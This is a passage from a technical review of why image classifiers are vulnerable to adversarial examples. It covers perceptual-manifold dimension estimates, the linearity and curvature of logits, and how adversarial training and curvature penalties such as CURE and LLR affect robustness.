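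They also argue that following the data manifold isn't enough to make a gradient interpretable. Changing the background of a dog photograph moves it along the manifold but has no bearing on whether the animal is a dog or a cat. An ideal classifier would respond only to the parts of the image that carry information about the class, which they call the signal. Their theory predicts that its gradient lies on this smaller "signal manifold". They also distinguish between weak robustness, robustness that matches the ideal classifier, and excessive robustness.

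*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) similarly reports that L2 adversarial training brought gradients closer to the data manifold on every task examined. In ordinary training, the gradients' alignment with the manifold started at chance, rose quickly and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Li and colleagues saw the same rise and decline on CIFAR-10.

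If robust training aligns gradients with the data, aligning the gradients directly might make a network robust. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* (Geyer, Bell and colleagues, 2023) reports that it does, at least against attacks that use gradients. *Persistent Classification* (2024) reports a similar experiment on a variant of MNIST, in which training for alignment made a network only slightly more robust to FGSM and PGD. Adversarial training helped significantly more, even though it aligned the gradients slightly less.

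One likely reason is that alignment measures only the gradient's direction. Doubling the gradient's length while keeping the margin fixed roughly halves the distance to the decision boundary but leaves the alignment unchanged. In the linear example, removing w_N would increase that distance from about 0.36 to 2 and align the gradient perfectly with the data. Any further gain in robustness would require a larger margin or a shorter gradient along the manifold.

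## The set of inputs a network accepts as a class

Salvatore and colleagues consider all possible images, whereas the accounts so far consider how a network behaves near natural data. They ask which images a network would confidently assign to a class such as "cat", and they call the set of these images the network's perceptual manifold for the class. In their view, adversarial examples exist because this set is vastly larger than the set of images people would call cats, so every image is close to some member of it.

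### Sampling and measuring the set

For images made of D numbers between 0 and 1, the perceptual manifold of class c is

{x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

where p(c | x) is the softmax probability. To find a member, Salvatore and colleagues start from an image of pure noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly step along the gradient that raises log p(c | x), clip any value that leaves the allowed range, and stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. This is much like PGD without a budget. From up to a million such images, they estimate the dimension of the set in two ways.

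The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal axes, it equals

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly 10. If one of the ten shrinks a little, the ratio falls slightly below 10, so *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer version of the count of directions.

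The other measure is the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, which Altinisik and colleagues applied to network layers. It uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability μ⁻ᵈ, so d can be estimated from the ratios of these distances. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their figures for networks as lower bounds.

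| | Natural images: participation ratio | Natural images: two neighbours | Network: participation ratio | Network: two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | about 10 | about 20 | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, 32-by-32 images, "a photo of a cat" | 10 | 21 | 2,650 of 3,072 | at least 412 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | about 20 | – | over 130,000 of 150,528 | – |
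| CLIP, full-size images of scenes | about 20 | about 45 | over 135,000 of 150,528 | at least 3,450 |

The ImageNet networks had a confidence threshold of 0.8. CLIP has no fixed classes, so its set contains all images whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a text prompt's embedding. A prompt of random letters gave the same dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise.

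The CLIP threshold is so strict that CLIP's "cat" set excludes ordinary cat photographs. Natural images score only about 0.3 with a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The table therefore compares two sets that overlap little, if at all.

### How certain the natural dimensions are

Other measurements of natural images are in the same range. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. They checked the method on images from a generator with a known number of free inputs. The estimate was about 10 with 10 free inputs, but only 20 to 32 with 128, no higher than with 64. When an estimate is near 20, the true dimension could therefore be considerably higher.

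Differences in contrast between photographs could lower some estimates of dimension further. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) made artificial data with 70 dimensions in which some samples were much stronger than others. A leading estimator, which combines distances with angles, gave a dimension of 22.8. Noise raises estimates because it disturbs the smallest distances first.

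*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) reports a far higher participation ratio for single CIFAR-10 classes, 260 compared with the 10 in the table. It also reports that 98 directions contain 90% of the variance. Under the formula above, that limits the ratio to at most 98/0.9² ≈ 121, so the paper's two figures can't both be right.

A natural dimension of 100 would still be far below 3,060. The argument depends much more on whether the network's figure accurately measures the dimension of the set of inputs it accepts as a class.

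### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues model the perceptual manifold as a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the D-dimensional space of images. The expected squared distance from a random noise image to its surface is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The second is the distance still to cover in the other d directions, and it is zero if the ellipsoid is wide enough.

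The radii are spread evenly between 6 and 30, which gives R ≈ 19.3. For d = 20 and D = 3,072, the squared distance is 3,052/6 ≈ 509, an L2 distance of 22.6, which is the same as the distance between two random images. For d = 3,072, the first term vanishes and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11, an L2 distance of 3.3. Salvatore and colleagues put this squared distance at about 50, which would give an L2 distance of 7. Both 3.3 and 7 exceed 1.74, the longest L2 step that a budget of 8/255 allows. The model therefore puts high-dimensional sets much closer than low-dimensional ones, but it does not quite explain ordinary attacks.

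The size of the ellipsoid matters as much as its dimension. If all its radii were ten times smaller, a 3,072-dimensional ellipsoid would be at a squared distance of about 430, nearly as far as the 20-dimensional one. Salvatore and colleagues chose the radii to give the full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly the estimated volume of a standard network's perceptual manifold, so the result depends on how well their samples represent that manifold.

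### Dimension, spread and volume

In the strict mathematical sense, the dimension of a perceptual manifold doesn't have to be measured, because it equals the dimension of the input space, here 3,072. A network's output is a continuous function of its input, so if p(c | x) is 0.95 at some image, it stays above 0.9 for every sufficiently small change in any direction. The set therefore contains a small 3,072-dimensional ball. This is true of any network, fragile or robust, whose output exceeds the threshold somewhere inside the cube of possible images.

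People still see a cat when a photograph has a little noise in it. Salvatore and colleagues represent human perception by a sample of natural images, but the set of images that people would accept is much larger. A perfectly robust network would have to accept those images too. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell observe in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) that such a network must classify correctly throughout a tube of radius ε around the data manifold, and this tube has as many dimensions as the whole space. Robustness therefore can't require a low-dimensional perceptual manifold in the strict sense.

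The participation ratio measures spread. A set with a variance of 1 in ten directions and 0.0001 in the other 3,062 has a strict dimension of 3,072 but a participation ratio of about 10.6. Conversely, a circle is one-dimensional but has a participation ratio of 2, and a curve that wanders through every direction could have a ratio in the thousands and still have no volume.

This weakens the inference from high dimension to "exponentially many" images. Volume depends exponentially on the number of dimensions, but it shrinks with each added dimension in which the set is less than one unit wide. A participation ratio near 3,072 shows only that the samples vary about equally in all directions, not how much of the space the network assigns to "cat".

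### What the starting noise contributes

The samples also begin as noise, which varies equally in all directions before the network has had any influence. Drawn from a finite sample, pure uniform noise has a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/N), where N is the number of images. For a million CIFAR-sized images this is 3,063, and the standard network's figure is about 3,060. At ImageNet resolution the formula gives about 130,800, compared with a reported value of over 130,000. (CLIP's figure of over 135,000 is more than a million independent images should give, so it may come from a larger sample.)

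The neighbour distances give a similar result. A rough calculation for a million images of pure noise gives a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of about 450 for CIFAR-10 and 3,400 for full-size CLIP inputs, close to the reported lower bounds of 500 and 3,450.

Three of the work's own results suggest why the figures agree. For the sets with the highest participation ratios, the squared distance from the starting noise to the finished sample is close to zero. The variances for standard networks cluster around 0.1 in every direction, close to the variance of uniform noise, 1/12 ≈ 0.083. The samples also have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. The sampler thus seems to stop almost where it started, so the participation ratio of a standard network mostly describes the noise. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the same bias in measurements of language models, where noise of equal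 strength in all directions pulls the ratio towards the ambient dimension.

Starting the sampler from different images could give a very different dimension. Images of a single random colour vary in only three directions. If the sampler had moved them as little as it moved the noise, the participation ratio would have been close to 3 for the same network and class. The appendices include a run that starts from natural images, but they report only the distance to the "truck" set, which was slightly shorter than from noise. They don't report the dimension for any starting point other than noise.

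Almost any noise image is close to an image that a standard network labels "cat" with over 90% confidence, and to another that it labels "truck". This supports the claim that every class has high-confidence regions nearby, whatever their dimension.

Fort and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without starting from noise. To search for a target class, they took a training image of a different class and changed it only along d random directions. Because two flat sets in a 3,072-dimensional space generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least 3,072, the team took the dimension of the class region to be 3,072 minus the smallest d that reached 50% confidence. It was above 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class, so about 70 random directions were enough to move an image from one class to another. The search had no distance limit, so these images need not be adversarial examples.

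### Robust networks under the same sampler

Differences between networks are harder to attribute to the starting noise, since every network starts from the same kind. Salvatore and colleagues sampled 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, one standard and 17 with some robustness, none of which had been trained to have a small perceptual manifold. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust, which had a two-nearest-neighbour dimension of about 150. The squared distance from the starting noise rose to about 600, more than the 512 that typically separates two unrelated noise images. They found the same relationship on ImageNet.

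Making a robust network confident therefore requires large changes to the image, and these changes move different noise images in a limited number of shared directions. This is a real property of the networks, but it is partly expected, because a network whose output changes slowly around noise images needs larger changes to reach any given confidence.

A lower participation ratio doesn't necessarily mean a smaller set. If the sampler left the noise in place and added a variance of 30 in each of ten directions, the ratio would fall from 3,072 to about 34 even though the samples had become more spread out. In the robust networks, the variances along different directions became much less equal, which Salvatore and colleagues interpret as compression in some directions.

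The threshold also affects the networks differently. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about test images, while robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident about those they classify correctly. A threshold of 0.9 therefore includes many ordinary photographs for a standard network but excludes most of them for a robust one, so the sampler has to find inputs that the robust network is unusually confident about. Setting the threshold at each network's usual confidence would show how much of the trend comes from this difference. The sampler also needed added noise or momentum in some cases, mostly for the more robust networks, and it failed for two combinations of network and class.

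Individual networks don't fit the simple version of the theory well. One with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. If a nearly full-dimensional set were close enough to every image for an attack to succeed, this network should have had almost no robustness. Noise images were about √600 ≈ 24 away from the perceptual manifolds of the most robust networks, yet one of these networks still misclassified 29% of test images under attacks of length 1.74 or less. An attack needs only a wrong label, which a network can give with much less than 90% confidence.

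Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend among ordinary networks of different widths. Those with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. The study didn't test adversarial robustness, and its measure of dimension reflects how easily a search can reach a region rather than how the region's samples spread. The two results are therefore compatible, but lower-dimensional class regions don't always go with greater robustness.

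The samples themselves are perhaps the best evidence that robust training changes what a network accepts. For the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples of the horse, dog and deer classes were recognisable, and these sets had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Most other samples still looked like noise. The main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

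### Attacks on and off the data manifold

On this account, an adversarial example is a point within the perturbation budget that belongs to another class's region, whether or not it is on the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues cite the on-manifold attacks that Stutz and colleagues found as evidence that leaving the manifold can't be the full explanation. They regard off-manifold attacks as a natural consequence of their own theory.

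Because the theory is so general, it doesn't predict which kind of attack will be common. Two networks could accept equally large sets of images as "cat", with one set crossing the data manifold in many places and the other almost nowhere. The sphere classifier was fragile on the manifold, while the Squiggles network was fragile almost only just off it.

The theory also doesn't explain why training produces such large sets. Part of the reason may be that a classifier with ten outputs has no output for "none of these". It must assign every possible image to one of its classes, and its training data determine those assignments only near natural images. That would explain why a network gives noise some label, but not why the images it confidently labels "truck" come so close to photographs of cats. Explaining that closeness still requires describing how the logits change around a natural image.

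## Linearity of the logits around a single input

A logit is linear around a natural image if it changes in proportion to the change in the image, so that a step twice as long has twice the effect. According to one influential account, adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear in this sense. In later measurements, adversarial training made networks even more linear.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "linear" and "flat" for three different properties:

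- logits that change in proportion to a change in the input,
- a data manifold that bends little after a layer has transformed it, and
- a loss that changes little when the network's weights change.

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix has exactly linear outputs, but it maps a circle of data to an ellipse, which is still curved. The loss may also change sharply with small changes to the matrix. The dispute about adversarial examples is mostly about the linearity of the outputs with respect to the input.

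### The linear explanation

Suppose an attacker may change every input of a linear classifier f(x) = w · x by up to ε. The most effective choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, all by the full ε. The output then changes by

ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · n · m

where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, a step of 8/255 in each and an average weight of 0.05, the output moves by about 4.8. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out, and typically move it by only about 0.09.

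*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* bases its account on this sum. Each input value changes by at most ε, but the combined effect on a linear model's output grows with the number of values, n. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks are linear enough to have the same weakness. Network designers choose near-linear components such as ReLUs because they are easier to train. A ReLU is a neuron that passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise.

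"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses the success of FGSM, which takes a single straight step, as its main evidence that the logits are nearly linear around an input. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, FGSM made a linear classifier mislabel 99.9% of test digits. A maxout network, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several linear functions, mislabelled 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of attacked images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

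Training on random noise with the same limit per pixel barely helped. The error rate under FGSM was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training. The linear account predicts this, because the effects of random noise on the output average to zero. Noise protected the Squiggles network, but the noise vector was 32 times as long as the attack vector.

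A much less linear model, an RBF network whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern, still mislabelled 55.4% of attacked digits, but with low confidence. Such units generalise poorly, and deeper networks that used similar units to resist attacks fitted even their training data badly.

### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin objected that linear classifiers don't always suffer from adversarial examples. Their images had a right half that was either black or white, and the SVM gave equal weight w to 5,000 pixels. Changing each of these pixels by 8/255, or about 0.031, changes the output by 5,000 × 0.031 × w, which grows in proportion to the number of pixels, as the linear explanation predicts. But the boundary is at mid-grey, so the output for a black or white image is 5,000 × 0.5 × w from the boundary, and this distance is also proportional to the number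 of pixels. The attack therefore covers about 6% of the distance to the boundary, however many pixels there are.

Fragility therefore depends on the attack's effect relative to the margin. Extra inputs help the attacker only if the margin grows more slowly than n, which happens when the inputs' contributions to the output mostly cancel. They mostly cancel when the boundary is tilted, because most of its weight lies in directions that do little to separate the classes.

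### Networks with random weights

Random weights also make the terms of w · x mostly cancel, where w is the weight vector and x is the input. A random w is almost perpendicular to any given x, so in d dimensions a step of about ‖x‖/√d along w is enough to change the sign of w · x.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves a similar result for random ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers. Individual ReLUs switch on or off as the input moves, but in a wide network each one contributes so little to the output that the gradient hardly changes. A single step along the gradient can therefore flip the sign of the output, as in a linear function.

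Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended this to convolutional networks, the kind that most image classifiers used for years. Their argument needs three facts, each of which holds with high probability for a given input:

1. The output is at most some constant a.
2. The gradient has at least some constant length C.
3. The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C.

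The slope then stays above 2C/3 along the whole path. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The distance needed is of order ‖x‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image with typical colour values around 0.5, this is about 0.5, the same as the usual L2 budget, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor.

Both results concern untrained networks, so the perturbations change arbitrary outputs rather than correct ones. Both also need strong assumptions. Daniely and Mehalel require smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLUs. The proof for ReLU networks requires layers far wider than those of any practical network, because the minimum width includes a logarithm raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers. Bartlett and colleagues also show that very deep random networks are almost constant,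 so small perturbations don't change their output. They left open whether trained networks keep the near-linear behaviour of random ones.

### The effect of image size

The accounts above make different predictions about larger images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size by shrinking high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They trained four kinds of network at each size on each of three datasets, with no defence and with three defences, including adversarial training. They measured the mean squared change per colour value that an L2 attack needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

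For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell by a factor of about six on food photographs and more than twenty on ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which of ten image generators made a picture. The table compares these results with the predictions for an increase from 64 to 400 pixels a side, which multiplies the number of inputs by 39.

| | Mean squared change needed | L2 length needed |
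|---|---|---|
| Linear, with fixed average weight and margin | about 1,500 times smaller | 6.25 times shorter |
| Random weights | 39 times smaller | unchanged |
| Measured, ResynthDB | 23 times smaller | 1.3 times longer |
| Measured, food photographs | 5.6 times smaller | 2.6 times longer |
| Linear, with margin proportional to the number of inputs | unchanged | 6.25 times longer |

Attacks on larger images needed smaller changes per pixel, but the decision boundary was farther away in L2. These networks therefore fall between the randomly weighted networks in the proofs and the SVM in Tanay and Griffin's example. Undefended networks varied more. On ResynthDB, the mean squared change needed to attack an undefended ResNet-50 was about 130 times smaller at the largest image size, so its boundary was also closer in L2.

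Shrinking a photograph removes fine detail as well as reducing the number of inputs, so a network trained on larger images may use cues that the small versions lack. That could explain why the effect was strongest on ResynthDB, where the generators probably leave only faint traces. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the effect comes from geometry and the data or from the architecture of the networks. But they found that the share of the space that image classes occupy shrinks rapidly as resolution rises, which undermines theorems that derive adversarial examples by assuming that classes are spread widely over the space.

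### Measurements on trained networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish three scales. Over a tiny step, no ReLU switches, so a ReLU network is exactly linear. Between unrelated images it is highly nonlinear. Adversarial attacks work at a scale in between, and there they measured

α = ‖∇N(x₀) − ∇N(x₀ + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x₀)‖

where ∇N(x₀) is the gradient of the network's output at a test image and v is a step away from it. α is zero for a linear function and 1 if the gradient has changed by as much as its original length.

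The experiments used steps up to the usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. α stayed very small in random directions but grew larger along the gradient, where small deviations accumulated. Even so, the logits closely followed the linear prediction along the path to an adversarial example. The average α was similar on both datasets, although ImageNet images had almost 50 times as many input dimensions, and the paper interprets this as a sign of near-linearity. This is weak evidence, because the paper's definition requires α to approach zero as the dimension grows, and the ImageNet budget was also half the CIFAR-100 budget.

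Their attack, MALT, provides a more practical test. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, whereas MALT aims at the nine whose boundaries it estimates to be closest. To estimate the distance to a class's boundary, it divides the difference between that class's logit and the predicted class's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients, which is exact for a linear classifier. On nine robust networks, a gradient attack on these targets succeeded on every image that AutoAttack fooled and on a few more, and on ImageNet it was about five times as fast. One of the classes it reached had only the 52nd-highest logit. The gradient at the clean image is therefore a good guide to which boundary is near, at least in networks trained to be robust.

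Ordinary networks look less linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to divide the line between two images into pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly linear. They reasoned that an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece if the linear explanation were literally true, but found that the line between them crossed many pieces. In ordinary networks, the median image-to-FGSM line had 36% more pieces per unit of length than a line in a random direction, although about a quarter of these lines had no more than the random ones. They concluded that the explanation's basic assumption is false.

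The number of pieces is a poor measure of how far a function departs from a straight line. If a logit's slope changes a thousand times along a line, alternately rising and falling by 0.1%, the logit has many pieces but is almost perfectly straight. It would be much less straight if its slope changed only once, but from positive to negative. Another experiment by Sotoudeh and Thakur suggests that many pieces in real networks have similar gradients. Lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images had between about 2,600 and 14,000 pieces on average, depending on the network. But for most images, about 90 to 220 evenly spaced gradients were enough to estimate each pixel's average effect to within 5%.

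They recognised that the linear explanation needs only a roughly constant gradient, and they also measured how much the gradient changes. Along the FGSM line, it differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. This is stronger evidence against near-linearity than the number of pieces. However, they describe the starting gradient as the one FGSM uses, which is the gradient of the loss. Softmax can lengthen that gradient even if the logits are exactly linear. In that case, with two classes, its length is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so it becomes 50 times as long as p falls from 0.99 to 0.5.

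The linear explanation requires the margin to keep falling at a similar rate along the attack until it reaches zero. Neither the number of pieces nor the change in the whole gradient tests this directly, but comparing attacks comes closer. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 38.0%, while PGD with 20 steps reduced it to 0.2%. FGSM's single straight step was therefore enough for about 60% of the images the network had classified correctly, but it missed adversarial examples for almost all the rest. After 20 epochs of further training on adversarial examples, the network's accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so the straight step worked almost as well as PGD.

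Melamed and colleagues also prove a near-linearity theorem for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, data in a flat subspace and steps perpendicular to that subspace. Training leaves the random initial weights unchanged in those directions, so the result resembles the proofs for random networks. The bound is too loose to establish near-linearity at the size of CIFAR-10. For a 3,072-neuron network with typical values for the activation function, it guarantees only that the perpendicular part of the gradient has a length of at least about 0.10, and it allows that part to change by 0.15 over a step of length 0.5.

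If the logits are nearly linear at this scale, they would keep changing just off the manifold at about the same rate as at the natural image. An attack would then succeed because the logits were already steep in its direction at that image. This bears on the off-manifold hypothesis because the weakness would be measurable at the natural image itself, although training may still be at fault for leaving the directions normal to the manifold unconstrained.

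### Slope and curvature

A linear function can be steep or shallow, and the linear explanation works only for steep ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived a bound that separates the two properties. They approximate the loss around an image by a quadratic function with gradient g and largest curvature ν. If the loss has to rise by c to reach the decision boundary, the shortest successful perturbation r satisfies

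‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. The same algebra applies to a margin that has to fall by c. The table gives the distance to the boundary for c = 2.

| Slope | Curvature | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 0.48 |

The first two functions are equally linear, but the first is ten times as fragile as the second. The third starts with the same shallow slope as the second, but its boundary is slightly closer than the first's. An attacker who relied on that initial slope would expect the boundary to be 5 away, so a one-step attack could make this network look much more robust than it is.

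Nearly linear logits can therefore be fragile or robust, and the steeper they are, the easier they are to attack. Curvature can also protect a network if it flattens the slope before the boundary, as in the RBF units, but the quadratic bound covers only curvature that helps the attacker.

A robust network must still be nonlinear on a larger scale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that a linear model can't be constant near its training points and also give different outputs for different points, whereas a deep network can. The outputs of such a network would be nearly constant around each image and change steeply between images.

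### How adversarial training reduces curvature

Adversarial training aims for a low loss everywhere within the perturbation budget. The loss is never negative, so if it stays close to zero throughout this region, it can't rise or curve much there. This holds only if the attack used in training is strong enough to find points where the loss is high. With one-step attacks, training can also lower the training loss by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image points in the wrong direction. The attack then fails even though there are still adversarial examples nearby, a problem known as gradient obfuscation.

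Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured this effect. For an image x and loss ℓ, they define γ as the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget:

γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|

On CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 for networks trained on attacks with one or two steps of PGD, and around 0.1 for networks trained on attacks with four or more. Bartlett and colleagues describe the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues as an attempt to eliminate near-linearity, but on this measure strong adversarial training increases near-linearity.

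To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or is only a by-product, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained for low curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and h is a short distance. The penalty uses this direction because the gradient tends to point where the curvature is high. Twenty epochs of training with this penalty raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD, with a budget of 8/255, from 0.0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Accuracy was about the same with 100 steps of PGD as with 20, and a gradient-free attack did worse than PGD, so obfuscated gradients probably don't explain the gain.

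Qin and colleagues penalise both the curvature and the slope. From the definition of γ, the change in the loss satisfies

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ

Their method, LLR, finds the perturbation where the linear approximation is worst and adds the two weighted terms on the right to the training loss. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for networks of the same design with a budget of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness.

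| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

The network with ordinary adversarial training lost about eight points of accuracy between the weak and the strongest attack, and the LLR network lost fewer than four. TRADES lost even less, so this resilience isn't unique to LLR. On ImageNet, LLR reached 47% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and its training was about five times as fast as adversarial training.

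They also argue that, under reasonable approximations, a small γ is enough to keep the adversarial loss low. A simple version of the argument relies on the loss never being negative. If the loss is low at x and almost linear around it, it can't be steep, because a steep straight line would drop below zero on one side. Specifically, δ · ∇ℓ(x) is at most ℓ(x) + γ, so the loss within the budget is at most 2ℓ(x) + 2γ. With a clean loss of 0.1 and a γ of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.4, and the correct class keeps a probability of at least 67%. In practice, this bound is not guaranteed, because γ comes from a gradient search that may miss the worst point.

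Unlike the loss, the logits can be negative, so they can be both linear and steep. A drop in the curvature of the loss doesn't show that the logits have become more linear, because they may only have become less steep. With two classes and exactly linear logits, the curvature of the loss is p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the difference between the logits, where p is the predicted probability of either class. Making the logits ten times less steep therefore reduces this curvature a hundredfold at the same confidence.

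Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the logits of robust networks have up to five times fewer linear pieces around images than those of ordinary networks. Melamed and colleagues tested more recent robust networks, published from 2020 to 2024, and found that the logits stayed close to straight lines. An attack that used only gradients also succeeded on every input where AutoAttack did, although AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't need gradients. Such networks resist more perturbations, but the perturbations that do fool them are comparatively easy to find.

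### Smaller logits and margins

Adversarial training also makes the logits smaller. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks had lower maximum logits and a smaller gap between the two largest logits, which is the margin when the prediction is correct. Many of their gaps were close to zero and few exceeded 5. The robust networks had 74.0% accuracy on clean images and 41.5% under attack, compared with 94.5% and 0.0% for the ordinary ones.

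A network with a smaller margin can be more robust, because the distance to the boundary also depends on the slope. Suppose an ordinary network has a margin of 10 that falls by 1,000 for each unit of L-infinity budget. The prediction changes at 0.01, or between two and three colour steps. If adversarial training reduces the margin to 2 and the slope to 50, the prediction changes at 0.04, or about ten colour steps. Slopes presumably vary less between images within one robust network, and Seguin and colleagues found that predictions with larger margins are more robust in that setting.

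Shrinking the logits does not by itself make a network robust, because dividing them all by ten reduces the margin, slope and curvature equally and leaves the boundary where it was. This helps to explain why defences that only penalise large logits have mostly failed under stronger attacks. Robust and ordinary networks also differ in which images they are confident about. Robust networks are more confident about objects on plain backgrounds. When the images of a class are ranked by confidence, about 12% have very different ranks in robust and ordinary networks, compared with about 1% between two robust networks.

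A new network can learn some robustness by training only on a robust network's logits for clean images. Seguin and colleagues built on earlier work that had shown this, and found that small changes to those logits, such as shuffling the ones for the less likely classes, can reduce or remove the benefit. This training could not help the linear classifier with leftover weights, whatever outputs it had to learn. In real networks, however, training on natural images evidently can change the slopes that attacks exploit, if the training targets carry enough information.

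## Flat and straight data manifolds inside trained networks

Near-linear logits seem to offer a short route to the off-manifold hypothesis:

1. The logits change linearly as an image moves along the data manifold.
2. A small step along the manifold therefore changes them only a little.
3. An attack of the same size changes them a lot.
4. The attack must therefore leave the manifold.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. Suppose an image has a margin of 4 that falls linearly as the image moves along the manifold. The decision boundary is 2 away if the margin falls by 2 per unit of L2 distance, but only 0.1 away if it falls by 40 per unit, which is well within the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. At that budget, the second step holds for this image only if the margin falls by less than 4/0.5 = 8 per unit.

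With a slope of 2 along the manifold, a step of 0.5 along it lowers the margin by at most 1. An attack of that length that uses up the whole margin must therefore get at least three quarters of its effect from directions normal to the manifold. Random noise also leaves the manifold, so this conclusion does not yet explain why the attack succeeds.

Several groups have measured whether networks flatten or straighten their data on the way to the logits. These measurements bear on the first step, but they can't supply the missing slope or show how a network behaves off the manifold. For example, removing the leftover weights from the linear classifier doesn't change its output for any natural input, yet makes it much harder to attack.

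### Curvature from layer to layer

The curvature of a manifold is how quickly it bends away from its tangent space. After a short step of length t, a curve with curvature κ is about κt²/2 from its tangent line. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r. In a layer with D activations, a d-dimensional manifold has D − d normal directions, and for each of them it has d such curvatures, called the principal curvatures.

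*Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (Kaufman and Azencot, 2023) averaged the absolute values of these curvatures at successive layers of image classifiers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average was 0.00016 for the pixels, rose sharply in the first block of layers, stayed at around 0.1 through most of the network, and jumped to 3.0 at the final linear layer, which produces the logits. Six networks, each trained on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, had the same step-like profile. In untrained networks, the curvature instead fell at the end, almost to zero in the VGG networks, so training didn't flatten the data at the logits.

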